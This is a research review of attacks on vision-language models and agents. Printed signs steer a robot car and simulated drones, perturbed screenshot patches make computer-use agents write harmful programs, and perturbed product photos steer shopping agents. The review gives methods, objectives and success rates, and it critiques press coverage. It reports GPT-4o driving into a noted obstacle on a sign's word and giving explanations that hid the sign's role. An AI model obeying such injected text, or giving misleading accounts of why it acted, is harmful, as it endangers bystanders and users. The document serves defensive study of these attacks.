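$$\max_{\pi}\; \sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbf{1}\big[f(p,\, g(I_i;\pi)) = y_i^{t}\big]$$

Here $g$ pastes the sign into picture $I_i$, $p$ is the system prompt, $f$ is the VLM and $y_i^{t}$ is the answer the attacker wants. The bracket equals 1 if the VLM gives that answer and 0 otherwise.

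The search selects the wording first. A second language model receives a description of the task, the target's system prompt and the attacker's goal, and generates a short phrase. Software pastes the phrase into the pictures in high-contrast colours, queries the target VLM and returns the score to the language model, which then generates another phrase. Burbano and colleagues stopped at ten phrases to save queries.

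The second stage chooses among the ten phrases and sets the colours of the letters and, in two of the three tasks, the background. It uses the cross-entropy method, which first draws designs at random from the whole range, scores them, and makes designs similar to the best ones more likely in the next draw. If most of the best designs have pale letters on a dark background, for example, the next draw contains more such signs. The paper also describes size, font and placement as part of a sign's appearance, but the main experiments searched only over wording and colour.

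Burbano and colleagues tested the method on GPT-4o and on InternVL2.5 8B, a small open model, in three tasks.

- In the emergency landing task, a drone has to choose between two rooftops in a simulated city, one of them crowded with people. The attack succeeds if the VLM picks the crowded roof, where the sign is.
- DriveLM is a driving system that puts a chain of questions about six camera views to a VLM before asking for an action. Burbano and colleagues put its questions to their two models, with still photographs from nuScenes. Success means that the VLM names the attacker's action, such as turning left while pedestrians are crossing.
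- CloudTrack helps a drone to find an object from a description. One model proposes candidates and a VLM checks them. The drone is looking for a patrol car of the Santa Cruz police, and the attacker puts police lettering on a civilian car. Success means that the VLM accepts the decoy.

The table gives success rates on the pictures used in the search and on new pictures that the search never saw.

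| Task and model | No sign | SceneTAP | CHAI | No sign, new pictures | CHAI, new pictures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Landing, GPT-4o | 0% | 6.3% | 72.8% | 0% | 71.4% |
| Landing, InternVL | 15.5% | 26.5% | 66.4% | 21.9% | 52.2% |
| DriveLM, GPT-4o | 6.2% | 55.7% | 81.8% | 2.1% | 81.9% |
| DriveLM, InternVL | 29.4% | 47.7% | 54.7% | 33.1% | 51.3% |
| CloudTrack, GPT-4o | 0% | 77.0% | 92.0% | 0% | 91.0% |
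| CloudTrack, InternVL | 14.5% | 42.5% | 92.5% | 15.0% | 66.5% |

The signs carried over to new pictures almost perfectly for GPT-4o and less well for InternVL. Burbano and colleagues attribute the difference to GPT-4o's better ability to read text, which would make the stronger model the easier target. On new driving pictures, InternVL named the attacker's action 33.1% of the time with no sign in view, so the sign added only 18 percentage points.

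The CloudTrack result is the highest and perhaps the least surprising, because the VLM has to decide whether a car belongs to a particular police department, and a person would also use the lettering on the car to decide. The attack is therefore closer to a forged number plate than to an injected command. The landing task better tests whether words can outweigh what the picture shows, because the people on the roof are visible.

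Designing a sign for a single view raised success in the landing task to 84.4% on that view, but the rate fell to 48.4% on new pictures. A simulated rain filter left GPT-4o's landing result unchanged and lowered its CloudTrack result from 91% to 80%. With InternVL, the filter raised the attack's success by about 10 points on both tasks. Rain is unlikely to make a sign more convincing, so ten-point differences in these tests may not be meaningful.

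Burbano and colleagues also tried pixel-based patches in the landing task, computed with full access to the weights of LLaVA-1.6. A patch covering 5.5% of the picture, enough to hide most of the roof, succeeded 10% of the time, and one covering 64% succeeded 40% of the time. The test involved no camera, so conditions were easier than for the printed patches discussed earlier. The sign tests did not include LLaVA-1.6, so the patch and sign results are only roughly comparable.

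### The printed signs and the robot car

For the physical trial, the researchers printed the optimised signs and placed them in front of a small robotic car in a university corridor. The VLM received frames from the car's front camera and answered with driving commands such as "continue" or "stop". The researchers either attached the sign to another small vehicle in the robot's path or stood it nearby. Lighting and the sign's position varied.

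| Model | No sign | Sign on another vehicle | Sign nearby |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 4.3% ± 6.7 | 87.8% ± 11.6 | 92.5% ± 3.7 |
| InternVL | 17.4% ± 12.6 | 54.3% ± 17.7 | 42.1% ± 17.6 |

For GPT-4o, the printed signs worked at least as well as the signs pasted into the driving photographs. The low-ε perturbations of 2016 did not hold up as well when printed. The paper mentions more than one hundred images but does not say how many the robot took, and the wide margins for InternVL suggest a small or very uneven sample. In the trials without an attack, the experimenters removed the object that carried the sign as well as the sign itself, so the comparison cannot separate the effect of the words from the effect of the object. Trials with a blank sheet in the same place would have separated the two.

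UC Santa Cruz's *Misleading text in the physical world can hijack AI-enabled robots* and The Decoder's *A printed sign can hijack a self-driving car* both use figures from the paper's first version, with 95.5% for object tracking, 81.8% for driving and 68.1% for landing. In the revised tables, tracking peaks at 92.5% and landing with GPT-4o is at 72.8%, although the revised introduction repeats the old figures. The Decoder also gives a success rate of over 87% for the robot, which is true of GPT-4o but not of InternVL. Its 92% figure for a drone landing comes from a continuous flight simulation in which the drone always chose the safe roof when there was no sign.

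### Recognising the obstacle and driving on

In one of the robot trials, GPT-4o described the vehicle ahead and the sign mounted on it. It wrote that the robot could hit walls or objects if it moved forward. It then told the robot to go forward anyway, on the grounds that the sign suggested this was safe.

The attack worked without hiding the obstacle. GPT-4o seems to have treated the sign as information about whether the way was clear, and to have given it more weight than its own description of the corridor. It had no way to check who had put the sign there, whereas a driver waved past a red light can see whether the person waving is a road worker. If this reading is right, better object recognition would not stop the attack, but a separate rule against driving into obstacles might.

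There is little evidence for this reading, because Burbano and colleagues present selected transcripts and do not count how often the model noticed the danger before following the sign. A VLM's written explanation may also differ from what determined its answer. In a DriveLM example, GPT-4o turned left across a crossing full of pedestrians. Its explanation cited the traffic signal and road markings, so someone reading the log would not learn that a stranger's sign had caused the turn.

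In two other driving examples, GPT-4o kept the car stopped for pedestrians despite a sign telling it to go. Changing only the colours of one of those signs made it drive on. UC Santa Cruz reports that the wording matters most but appearance can still decide the outcome, and that the researchers don't yet know why. Since VLMs can give different answers to the same picture, these single examples could also be partly due to chance.

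### Attacking without knowing the question

CHAI's attacker has the system prompt and can test attacks on the target model. *Physical Prompt Injection Attacks on Large Vision–Language Models* presents an attack, PPIA, that requires neither. It is black-box in a stricter sense than usual, because the attacker cannot send inputs to the deployed system or see its outputs. It is also query-agnostic, meaning the attacker does not know what the user will ask. The attacker has only public information, such as the name of the model or product.

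Whether a chatbot follows a written instruction in an image can depend on the name the instruction uses. In a small trial, the researchers gave four chatbots a name and asked them to count the stoplights in a picture that also contained a written instruction. All four followed the instruction when it used their assigned name and ignored it when it used a different one. When it used no name, ChatGPT and Claude followed it, while Gemini and ByteDance's Doubao kept counting. The signs in the main tests therefore address the system by name, which helps the attack only if the operator has told the VLM what it is called.

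To choose the text, a language model writes about 100 candidate instructions. Software puts each one on an everyday object, such as a paper bag, and pastes the object into pictures at random positions, sizes and angles. A stand-in model, Llama 3.2 11B, then tries to read the text. The score for a candidate $P$ over $K$ pictures is

$$\mathcal{L}(P) = -\frac{1}{K}\sum_{j=1}^{K}\sum_{b} \log p_j(x_b^*)$$

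where $p_j(x_b^*)$ is the probability that the stand-in gives to the correct word-piece $x_b^*$ in picture $j$. A piece that it reads with 90% confidence adds about 0.1, and one that it reads with 10% confidence adds 2.3. The lowest total wins. The score measures only whether the text is legible, not whether a model would follow it, and since it adds up over the whole text, it tends to favour short instructions. In a physical check with three candidates, the one with the best score was the most successful and the one with the worst score never worked.

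The attacker chooses where to put the sign by running frames of the scene through CLIP and averaging the attention each region receives over time. The sign goes in the highest-scoring region that the attacker can reach and legally use. In a physical test of three positions, the attack succeeded 70% of the time in the least promising position and 87% of the time in the most promising.

In the simulated tests, ten models answered questions, planned tasks and navigated in a virtual city and virtual indoor spaces. The models were GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, GPT-4 Turbo, three early Gemini versions, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.5 Haiku and two sizes of Llama 3.2. All date from 2024 or earlier, so the results don't show how the models of late 2026 would respond.

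The paper's headline success rate is "up to 98%", but the mean over all models, tasks and simulators is 79.5%. One Gemini version averaged 98%, GPT-4o 93%, the smaller Llama 63% and Claude 3.5 Haiku 28%. The researchers attribute Haiku's low rate to its weaker reading of text in images. GPT-4o mini followed the sign in 92% of planning tasks in the virtual city but in only 20% of question-answering tasks there.

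An attack counted as successful if the reply contained the word the sign demanded. Under this rule, a reply that quoted the sign to reject it would also count, as would a navigation reply that told the vehicle to stop for an ordinary reason, if the word was "stop". The paper reports no rates for the same scenes without a sign, so it is hard to know how much this inflates the reported success rates.

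### Distance, angle and light

For the physical test, the researchers used a small ground vehicle that sent its camera pictures to a server, where the VLM chose the next movement. They tested six of the ten models, on navigation tasks only. Success rates ranged from 80% to 98%, with a mean of 93.5%. The researchers then varied the conditions one at a time. The means below are simple averages over the six models.

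| Condition | Mean success | Lowest to highest model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 m away | 93% | 81–99% |
| 2 m | 90% | 67–98% |
| 3 m | 77% | 50–89% |
| 4 m | 60% | 36–71% |
| 5 m | 23% | 5–36% |
| Straight on | 92% | 67–99% |
| 20° to the side | 91% | 67–99% |
| 45° | 71% | 53–82% |
| 60° | 15% | 3–31% |
| Daytime | 91% | 61–100% |
| Dusk | 89% | 62–98% |
| Night | 86% | 55–97% |

Lighting had little effect on the attack, but viewing angle had a large effect beyond 45 degrees, although the paper describes the attack as highly robust to viewpoint. At 60 degrees, a sign appears half as wide as from straight ahead, and the letters crowd together. Blur also weakened the attack. The mean fell from 92% on smooth floors to 41% on rough grass, where the vehicle shook.

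Letters appear smaller in the picture as the camera moves away from the sign. They are a fifth as high at 5 m as at 1 m, and a tenth as high at 10 m. Ten volunteers rated the readability of the text at 5 m as 2 out of 5. A larger sign would work from farther away. The researchers also point out that a vehicle heading toward the sign will get a better view of it, so the attacker can wait for the vehicle to come closer.

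In the simulations, as the text got smaller, some models failed to read it before people did. When the object with the sign covered 5% of the picture in the virtual city, the volunteers still rated the text 4 out of 5. GPT-4o followed it 84% of the time and GPT-4 Turbo 72%, but the other four models followed it at most 22% of the time. Such attacks should work from farther away as models get better at reading small text.

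### How much this says about real vehicles

Burbano and colleagues note that an attacker could hide a sign's message from people nearby by writing it in a language they don't read, and they show GPT-4o following signs in Chinese, Spanish and a mixture of Spanish and English. In the PPIA tests, GPT-4o followed Chinese, French and Spanish signs 87–88% of the time, compared with 95% for English. The rate dropped from 98% to between 19% and 24% for GPT-4 Turbo, and from 92% to between 12% and 18% for the larger Llama. Hiding the message this way worked well against only one of the six models. However, even passers-by who can read an odd sentence on a poster have little reason to think that it is aimed at a machine.

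A second objection is that the test vehicles differed from many self-driving cars. One was a robot car in a corridor, another was a small ground vehicle at walking distance from its sign, and the drones flew only in simulation. The driving test used still photographs and general-purpose VLMs. Many self-driving cars also have radar or lidar, which measures distance with laser light, and separate software that brakes for obstacles whatever a language model recommends. The reports on the two robot trials describe no such safeguard. *Physical Prompt Injection Attacks on Large Vision–Language Models* notes that real-time constraints currently limit the use of VLMs in safety-critical driving control, where they mostly serve as auxiliary components.

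Burbano and colleagues reply that they tested off-the-shelf models because some commercial vehicle controllers allow their use, and that training a model for driving does not alone make it resistant to attack. They also doubt that simple defences would work on a public street. A robot could ignore all text, or accept instructions only from people it can authenticate, but then it could not respond to a road worker holding up a sign. In the PPIA tests, masking all text in the picture was the most effective defence, but it removed useful signs along with the malicious one. Burbano and colleagues conclude that the machine must judge whether an instruction suits its situation and mission.

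Alvaro Cardenas, a senior researcher on CHAI, told UC Santa Cruz that he expects VLMs to play a major role in future robots and that researchers should look for weaknesses before anyone exploits them. That is a good reason to do the experiments, but they provide no evidence that a printed sign can steer a self-driving car now on the road.

The case is stronger for tasks where the words are the main evidence. Lidar can show that a roof is crowded or a corridor is blocked, which lets a fixed rule override the VLM, but it cannot show which police department a car belongs to. A search drone that relies on lettering, or a delivery robot looking for the right door, therefore has no such check on the VLM.

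## Perturbed images captured in desktop screenshots

Photographing an image tends to degrade small perturbations, but a screenshot involves no printer, lens or sensor. If one pixel of a wallpaper is changed by 8 units and the wallpaper is displayed at its original size, the screenshot records exactly that change. Computer-use agents take screenshots repeatedly as they work, so an altered image on the screen can reach the model many times without the user uploading it.

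Aichberger and colleagues built a white-box, targeted attack on agents that take desktop screenshots. They hid altered image regions, which they call malicious image patches, in a desktop wallpaper and in the picture of a social media post. A patch captured in a screenshot is meant to make the agent drop the user's task and write a specific harmful program instead.

### From screenshot to command

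In the tests, the agent's software took screenshots of 3239×2159 pixels. The attacker controlled either a 1000×1000 square at the centre of the wallpaper (14.3% of the screenshot) or the 900×900 picture in the post (11.6%), though the paper puts both at about one-seventh. Size matters for such attacks. *Adversarial Images Hijack Web Agents from Visual Grounding to Browser Execution* (2026) reports that mean success rose from 62.8% to 97.4% when the perturbed picture filled 10% of the screenshot instead of 2%.

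The perturbation limit was 25/255, above the 16/255 that Kurakin and colleagues stayed within in 2016. To make the perturbation on the wallpaper harder to notice, the attackers weakened it toward the corners of the square, which lowered the average limit to about 3/255.

The screen parser then processes the screenshot. The attackers couldn't compute gradients through it, so they ran it first, kept its output fixed and optimised the pixels of the annotated screenshot. This relies on the perturbation not changing the parser's output. Their software checked at intervals for numbered boxes on the patch and would have gone back to an earlier version if any had appeared, but none did. On the social media page, the attacker can't move the picture, so they choose a different one if the parser draws a box across it.

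The screenshot is then shrunk, and the search for the patch included this step, so the patch only had to work on the smaller image. This is much easier than attacking through a phone photograph, because the attacker knows the resizing step in advance and it is the same every time.

The patch has to override all the text that the VLM receives with the screenshot. This text came to about 4,000 tokens for the desktop, where the parser found 18 elements, and 5,200 for the social media page, where it found 62.

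Finally, the software runs only commands in a set format, so the attackers designed the patch to make the agent output the entire program, token by token. One program, 33 tokens long, opens a terminal and overloads the computer. The other, 52 tokens long, opens a pornographic website. A patch could instead steer the agent toward a harmful goal and let it write the commands, but Aichberger and colleagues found that this often failed because the agent couldn't work out the program.

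### One screen or many

The tests ran in Windows Agent Arena, a Microsoft test environment with 154 computer tasks in 12 domains. The agent used Llama 3.2 Vision, a family of open models from Meta, mostly the 11-billion-parameter version. An attack counted as a success if the model's answer matched the target program exactly. The success rates therefore measure what the model wrote, and the experimenters assumed the software would then run it.

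A patch optimised for one task and one screenshot worked every time on that pair. It also worked for new tasks on the same screenshot, at rates from 57% to 100% under greedy decoding, where the model always writes the most probable next token. It never worked on new screenshots, for either image or either target program.

Moving the icons was enough to defeat the attack, even though the new desktop screenshots kept the same wallpaper and patch. This is probably because the vision encoder's representation of each part of the image depends on the other parts, and the parser's text changes when the icons move. A patch optimized on only one screen can depend on details of that screen.

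Aichberger and colleagues then optimised each patch over the 144 combinations of 12 tasks and 12 screenshots. On 12 new tasks and 12 new screenshots, these universal patches succeeded 100% of the time under greedy decoding and 75% to 90% of the time at temperature 1, where the model picks each token at random according to its probability.

The length of the program helps explain the drop. The search stops once every token of the target has a probability above 99%. At temperature 1, the chance of producing the whole program is the product of these probabilities. If each token had a probability of exactly 99%, the two programs would appear with probability

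$$0.99^{33} \approx 0.72 \qquad \text{and} \qquad 0.99^{52} \approx 0.59$$

The wallpaper patch produced the 52-token program 90% of the time on new pairs, which corresponds to a probability of about 99.8% per token. Longer programs would need a higher probability per token to appear as reliably.

Finding the universal patches took much more computation. The one-screen patches took up to 600 steps for the wallpaper and 3,000 for the post, while the universal ones took 20,000 and 28,000. Each step of the universal search also processed eight combinations of task and screenshot, so the wallpaper search processed 160,000 combinations instead of 600, or about 270 times as many. All the experiments ran on one machine with eight data-centre GPUs, and the evaluations took roughly 300 hours. A small company could afford such a machine, and the attacker can reuse a finished patch without repeating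 the search.

The 100% rates apply to a narrow range of screens. The patch stayed at the centre of the same wallpaper with no icon over it, but in normal use an open browser window may cover it completely. The altered post was always the first in the feed, and only the posts after it changed. The study used just nine patches, so each rate describes one patch tested many times and doesn't show how often a new attempt with another picture would work.

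### Another parser, a longer task and another model

An attacker may know which VLM an agent uses but not which parser. To test this case, Aichberger and colleagues replaced the original parser, OmniParser, with one that combines an object detector and a text reader. The table gives success rates for the universal patches on new tasks and screenshots.

| Patch and target program | Original parser, greedy | Original parser, temperature 1 | Other parser, greedy | Other parser, temperature 1 |
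|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wallpaper, terminal command | 100% | 89% | 59% | 36% |
| Wallpaper, website | 100% | 90% | 40% | 24% |
| Post, terminal command | 100% | 75% | 62% | 29% |
| Post, website | 100% | 84% | 98% | 71% |

Three of the four patches lost 38 to 60 points under greedy decoding, while the fourth was almost unaffected. Each row has only one patch, so it is hard to tell whether something about the fourth case made it more robust or the search happened to find a better pattern. Aichberger and colleagues expect optimising over several parsers to help.

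Agents usually see an image partway through a task, when their input already contains notes and earlier actions. In this test, the user asked for a summary of the latest content on the social network Bluesky, and the agent started from a desktop with no open windows. It reached the site in one to ten steps. The researchers then placed the patch on their stored screenshots of the site and gave them to the model with its accumulated notes.

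With the agent's earlier steps included, the terminal patch worked on new screenshots 67% of the time under greedy decoding and the website patch 42%. Both had reached 100% without those steps. The patches remained effective, as the paper says, but the agent's history evidently weakened them. At temperature 1, the rates were 45% and 38%, but these figures appear to come from only one of five runs because the agent itself failed to reach the site in the other four. A practical agent would probably use a lower temperature, which would also favor the attack.

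Changing the model had the largest effect. Aichberger and colleagues optimised one wallpaper patch for three versions of Llama 3.2 Vision at once, which took about 74,000 steps. The three versions were the 11-billion-parameter base model and the instruction-tuned models with 11 billion and 90 billion parameters. On all three, the patch succeeded 100% of the time under greedy decoding and at least 91% of the time at temperature 1.

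They then tried the patch on the 90-billion-parameter version without instruction training, which they had left out of the search. The patch never worked on this model at any temperature, even with the tasks and screenshots used to build it, although the model was closely related to all three targets and the same size as one of them. The patch slightly raised the probability of the target program, but far too little to produce its 33 exact tokens. Perturbations with less demanding goals can transfer to more models, including some closed commercial ones.

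### The claim about resizing and compression

Scientific American's *The New Frontier of AI Hacking* reported that the hidden command "even survived resizing and compression". The claim about resizing is true only in a limited sense. Every successful patch worked after the agent's resizing step, but the attackers had included that step in their search for patches. They did not test a patch at a different display resolution or browser zoom, which would change the scale of the image the VLM receives.

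The paper and its appendices report no compression test. They mention recompression only as a possible defence, alongside blurring and random cropping, which could "partially suppress" the perturbation but also make the agent less accurate. The preprint's first version, *Attacking Multimodal OS Agents with Malicious Image Patches* (Aichberger, Paren and colleagues, 2025), treats resizing the same way. The magazine may have got the claim from an interview, but it names no source.

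Compression matters most for the social media version of the attack, because a platform may recompress every picture its users upload. The researchers put their patch directly on screenshots of the site and never uploaded it, so it is unknown whether the patch would survive a platform's compression.

### Changed text, changed action and changed computer state

A model can write a harmful command that never runs. The software may not recognise the format, or the agent may type the command into the wrong window. Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *AgentHijack*, followed each attack through to the state of the computer at the end and measured success at three points:

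- The text changed if the model's answer contained the full target string.
- The action changed if the software recognised the answer as the target action, which meant opening a terminal and entering the command.
- The computer's state changed if a final check found the intended damage, such as a copied private key, an altered configuration file or a stopped service.

The patches measured 700×500 pixels and had a budget of about 32/255, larger than in the Llama tests. The researchers optimised them separately for each model and placed them as ordinary pictures on two kinds of webpage they controlled: a GitHub project page and a copy of a page from CSDN, a Chinese platform for technical blogs. A working browser displayed the patches, and a new screenshot captured them for the models.

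The experiment tested five open models. Two were general-purpose models from Alibaba's Qwen family and ran in the same agent software. The other three came from projects for computer-use agents, and each ran in its own software. Each model was tested with 15 attack goals on two pages during four harmless tasks, for 120 trials per model and 600 in all.

| Model | Changed text | Changed action | Changed computer state |
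|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 89.2% | 66.7% | 55.8% |
| Aguvis-7B | 83.3% | 50.0% | 25.0% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 70.8% | 43.3% | 14.2% |
| EvoCUA-8B | 79.2% | 50.0% | 6.7% |
| UI-TARS-1.5-7B | 100.0% | 25.0% | 0.0% |
| All trials | 84.5% | 47.0% | 20.3% |

The first column can be misleading. UI-TARS produced the target string in every trial, but none of its trials ended with the intended damage because the agent clicked in the wrong places or repeated the same actions. EvoCUA tended to keep inspecting the page, and Aguvis often wrote explanations or incomplete commands. The smallest model, Qwen3.5-4B, accounted for 67 of the 122 trials in which the attack changed the computer's state.

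The 100% rates in the Llama tests correspond to the first column of this table. The comparison may be a little unfair to Aichberger and colleagues. Their target was a whole program in the format the agent's software accepts, so fewer answers should fail at the second stage. Some could still fail at the third stage, since a program that clicks and types can go wrong if the screen isn't in the expected state.

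It is also unclear where the AgentHijack attacks failed between the first and second stages. The results table lists the text rate as an online measurement, but other passages describe it as offline, taken before the patch went onto a webpage. If some of those measurements were offline, the drop from 84.5% to 47.0% includes damage from browser rendering as well as answers that the software rejected. Liu and colleagues name rendering, cropping, compression and small layout changes as causes of failure, but did not measure them separately.

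In a control test, a patch produced the target string in 11 of 12 attempts at the position for which the researchers had optimised it, but in none of 96 attempts at eight other positions around it. Aichberger and colleagues kept their patches in place, so they did not test Scientific American's claim that the wallpaper attack worked as long as the patch was "somewhere in frame". On a real page, scrolling a little or opening a sidebar moves every picture. An attacker can optimise a patch for several positions, as later work on shopping pages does, but this makes a working patch harder to find.

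The AgentHijack controls also show that the optimised pattern caused the result, a question that the physical tests on VLMs mostly left open. Harmless pictures of the same size in the same places did not trigger the attack, and random patches did not reliably produce the target string. However, all four harmless tasks required the agent to open a terminal anyway. An agent that is booking a hotel would have to depart further from its task, so the attack might succeed less often.

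In one successful trial, the user asked for help installing a program. The agent opened a terminal, ran the attacker's command, and then went back to the installation. A user who checked only whether the task was finished would have had no reason to suspect anything. Both research groups therefore suggest checking an agent's actions before it takes them, though neither tested its proposal. Aichberger and colleagues propose a separate module that sees only the user's request and the planned action, which would keep the patch from influencing it. Liu and colleagues suggest extra confirmation before an agent writes to the terminal or changes the system.

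### One success in a million

Aichberger and colleagues concede that their attack works only if an agent comes across the patch and runs a VLM for which the attacker optimised it. But they argue that agents may one day have hundreds of millions of users, as chatbots do, so even a success rate of one in a million would compromise hundreds of computers.

The multiplication is correct, but it treats success as a small chance that applies to everyone. A more useful estimate separates the conditions:

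$$\text{compromised computers} = N \times m \times e \times s$$

Here $N$ is the number of agents in use, $m$ is the share that run a model the patch was built for, $e$ is the share of those that capture the patch in a position where it works, and $s$ is the attack's success rate against those agents. Suppose there are 300 million agents and 1% of them run a matching model. If one in 4,000 of those captures the patch in a working position, the patch reaches 750 agents. At a success rate of 40%, the attacker compromises 300 computers, or one for every million agents in use.

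If no agent runs a matching model, $m$ is zero and the size of $N$ doesn't matter. This is a serious problem for the comparison with chatbots, because the most popular ones run on closed models whose weights an attacker can't inspect. Lukas Aichberger told Scientific American that his team needs access to the model inside the agent. The attack's failure on the omitted Llama model suggests that it can fail even on a different version of an open model. However, Seip and Hein (2026), in *Preference Redirection via Attention Concentration*, report that their perturbed product pictures, which steer shopping agents toward one product, also work on fine-tuned (further trained) versions of the models they attacked.

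The argument is stronger for agents built on open models, whose users are fewer but each face a far higher risk. An attacker can also seek these users out. A project page for software developers probably attracts more of them than a celebrity photo does, and Aichberger and colleagues point out that advertisements can target likely users. The attacker can post many patches, each for a different model, and needs only a few to work.

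They also describe how $e$ could grow without further effort. A hijacked agent could share the post that hijacked it, so that other agents capture the patch and share it in turn, as a computer worm spreads. They call this, to their knowledge, the first demonstration of such a worm, but no agent in their experiments shared a post or passed a patch to another agent. The two programs they tested opened a website and overloaded a computer. For a worm to spread, each new copy would have to survive the platform's processing and appear at a suitable place and scale on the next screen, in front of an agent with a matching model. Scientific American reported that there were no known attacks of this kind outside experiments.

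## Perturbed product images on webpages

A seller who uploads a perturbed product photo can't choose where the shop displays it, unlike an attacker who places a patch in a wallpaper. The shop's ranking sets the photo's position, and both that position and the products around it can change each time the page loads. A web agent, which is a VLM that operates a browser, compares the photo with its competitors before it clicks. The attacker controls only one thumbnail and has to get the agent to choose it without knowing what the rest of the page will look like.

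### When "click 21" selects another product

Many web agents choose from a list of labeled elements rather than picking a point on the screen. The agent's software lists and labels the elements that a user could click, then sends the VLM the list and a screenshot. The VLM answers in prose, perhaps with a sentence of reasoning followed by "click 21". A parser extracts the command and discards the rest, and the software has the browser click the element labeled 21.

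The software assigns new labels each time the page loads. Suppose an attacker sells a kettle, and the shop inserts an advertisement between two visits:

| Label | First visit | After reloading |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | Steel kettle | Advertised kettle |
| 21 | Attacker's kettle | Steel kettle |
| 22 | Glass kettle | Attacker's kettle |

If a perturbation makes the VLM write "click 21" on both visits, as the attacker intended, the browser selects the attacker's kettle on the first visit and a competitor's on the second, because the kettle's label has changed. If the kettle were equally likely to appear under any of five labels, including 21, this perturbation would win the attacker one sale in five. Agents that answer with screen coordinates have the same problem, because the kettle's coordinates also change.

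The attack can also fail at the parser, because a VLM can generate a long recommendation of the attacker's kettle and still end with a command for a different one.

### What earlier attacks counted as success

The highest published success rates are for the attacker with the most control. *EnvInjection* (Wang, Bloch and colleagues, 2025) describes an attack, now called WebInject, in which the attacker owns the webpage and can change any pixel on it by up to 16/255. An attack succeeded if the VLM's answer exactly matched a target action, usually a click at a randomly chosen point. The average success rate was 96–98% on each of five open models. A fixed point is a sensible target because the attacker also controls the page's layout.

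Wang and colleagues also found that a screenshot can differ from what the browser drew, because computers convert colours to suit the monitor and the screenshots contained the converted values. Perturbations that ignored this conversion failed every time. This is surprising, since changes in brightness and contrast did little damage to the perturbations of 2016, but an attack that targets exact coordinates fails if a single digit is wrong. The researchers trained a small neural network to imitate each monitor's conversion, so their search could allow for it.

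A seller has much less control. Wu, Shah and colleagues (2024), in *Dissecting Adversarial Robustness of Multimodal LM Agents*, let the attacker perturb one image that filled less than 5% of the page. They wrote 200 attack tasks, called VWA-Adv, for VisualWebArena, a test environment with shopping, classified-ad and forum sites. A script judged success from the final state of the site and, for some goals, from the agent's answer. (*WAInjectBench* (2025), a benchmark for detecting such attacks, likewise lists the VWA-Adv attacker as a malicious user and the WebInject attacker as a website owner.)

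In VWA-Adv, controlling text that the agent read often did not achieve the attacker's goal. Some of the agents used a small open model to caption the page's images, and the attackers perturbed their image to control its caption. They succeeded for 92% of captions, but the GPT-4o agent that read those captions reached the attacker's goal in only 31% of tasks. The older GPT-4V reached it in up to 67%. Without captions, the attackers had to rely on transfer from CLIP models, and the rate for GPT-4o was 10%.

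*Environmental Injection Attacks against GUI Agents in Realistic Dynamic Environments* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) presents Chameleon, an attack that optimises an image over simulated pages. These pages copy the layouts of six real websites but shuffle the content and the image's position. An attack succeeded only if the VLM's answer exactly matched a command to open a particular web address. With a perturbation budget of 32/255, average success rates ranged from 17% to 50% across four open models. Zhang and colleagues also built patches in the style of the wallpaper attack, using 12 screenshots for each, but these averaged only 6–11% on the shuffled pages.

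### Optimising over rearranged pages

In *Adversarial Images Hijack Web Agents from Visual Grounding to Browser Execution*, Han, Li and colleagues present WebMirage, which is designed for labels that change. While preparing the image, the attacker has white-box access to the agent's code and the VLM's weights. The image is then fixed. The attacker can't edit the page or see the running agent, and doesn't know the exact request, the competing products or the label the image will receive.

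The method first finds the slots on a page, meaning the positions that hold the same kind of item at about the same size, such as the boxes of a product grid. At each step of the search, software puts the attacker's image in a random slot and fills the others with random competing pictures. It then rebuilds the list of labels and changes the target answer to match. In the kettle example, the search aims for "click 21" on the first page and "click 22" on the second:

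$$\min_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon}\; \mathbb{E}_{k,z}\Big[L\big(f(I(x+\delta,\,k,\,z),\; q_k),\; y_k\big)\Big]$$

Here $k$ is the slot, $z$ is the set of competing pictures and $I$ is the resulting screenshot. The text input $q_k$ includes the new list of labels, and $y_k$ is the answer that names the attacker's item on that page. This is expectation over transformation with rearranged pages in place of rotations and lighting changes.

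An ordinary targeted attack optimizes the image to make the model produce the entire target answer, including reasoning that the agent's parser discards. In the last part of their method, Han and colleagues used a program-analysis tool to trace which parts of the answer reach the browser, and counted only those tokens in the loss. This cut the average target from 88 tokens to 9.5 and raised the success rate from 70.4% to 91.9%. The search converged after 441 rounds on average, whereas with the full answer it had not converged after 1,500.

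### Clicks on live shopping sites

The tests covered four agent configurations and 2,250 tasks. Two of the configurations were SeeAct and WebVoyager, general-purpose web agents that each ran with five open VLMs of 4 to 34 billion parameters. They worked on 1,710 tasks across 13 public websites, including Amazon, Walmart, Airbnb and the childcare site Care.com. The other two were versions of the VisualWebArena agent, which ran with a sixth VLM, CogVLM, on 540 tasks in a sandbox shop. The VLMs are much less capable than the commercial models of 2026.

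The public sites were live rather than recorded. The researchers replaced one existing picture on the page with a perturbed version in their own browser and uploaded nothing. The rankings, advertisements and layouts were therefore real, but, as with the social media patches, the perturbed picture never went through the site's image processing.

An attack succeeded if the agent clicked on the attacker's item. Han and colleagues kept only tasks that the agent had completed without an attack by choosing a different item, so no success could be due to luck. All three image attacks had a perturbation budget of 16/255.

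| Agent | WebMirage | Chameleon | VWA-Adv |
|---|---|---|---|
| SeeAct | 90.0% | 16.7% | 14.5% |
| WebVoyager | 85.4% | 17.9% | 15.6% |
| VisualWebArena, text list of elements | 96.2% | 18.4% | 8.9% |
| VisualWebArena, numbered boxes on screenshot | 95.8% | 16.6% | 9.3% |
| Average | 91.9% | 17.4% | 12.1% |

The two older attacks scored low partly because neither targeted the agent's click. VWA-Adv targeted a caption or, for the two agents without a captioner, the VLM's written reasoning, but this often didn't produce the intended click. Chameleon targeted one fixed command for every page.

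However, the test that produced the 17.4% put Chameleon at a disadvantage. Han and colleagues halved its original budget and replaced its target, a command to open a web address, which works the same way on every page. The new target was "click" followed by the label that the attacker's item had on one reference page, so the command no longer refers to that item once the labels change. The comparison is good evidence that fixed click commands fail, but it doesn't show how often Chameleon would open its web address on these sites. Han and colleagues left out WebInject because it needs control of the whole page.

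Even with the full answer as its target, WebMirage reached 70.4%, so most of its lead over Chameleon must come from something other than the shorter target. The most likely cause is updating the label for each page, although no test removed that step alone.

After clicking the attacker's item, SeeAct completed the purchase, booking or choice of provider in 86.9% of all runs. In 265 runs it clicked the item but did not finish, most often because of a login page (115 runs) or a pop-up (84). The agent strayed from the task on its own in only 25. Han and colleagues say that the platforms' databases did not change, so a "completed" purchase presumably ended before an order was placed.

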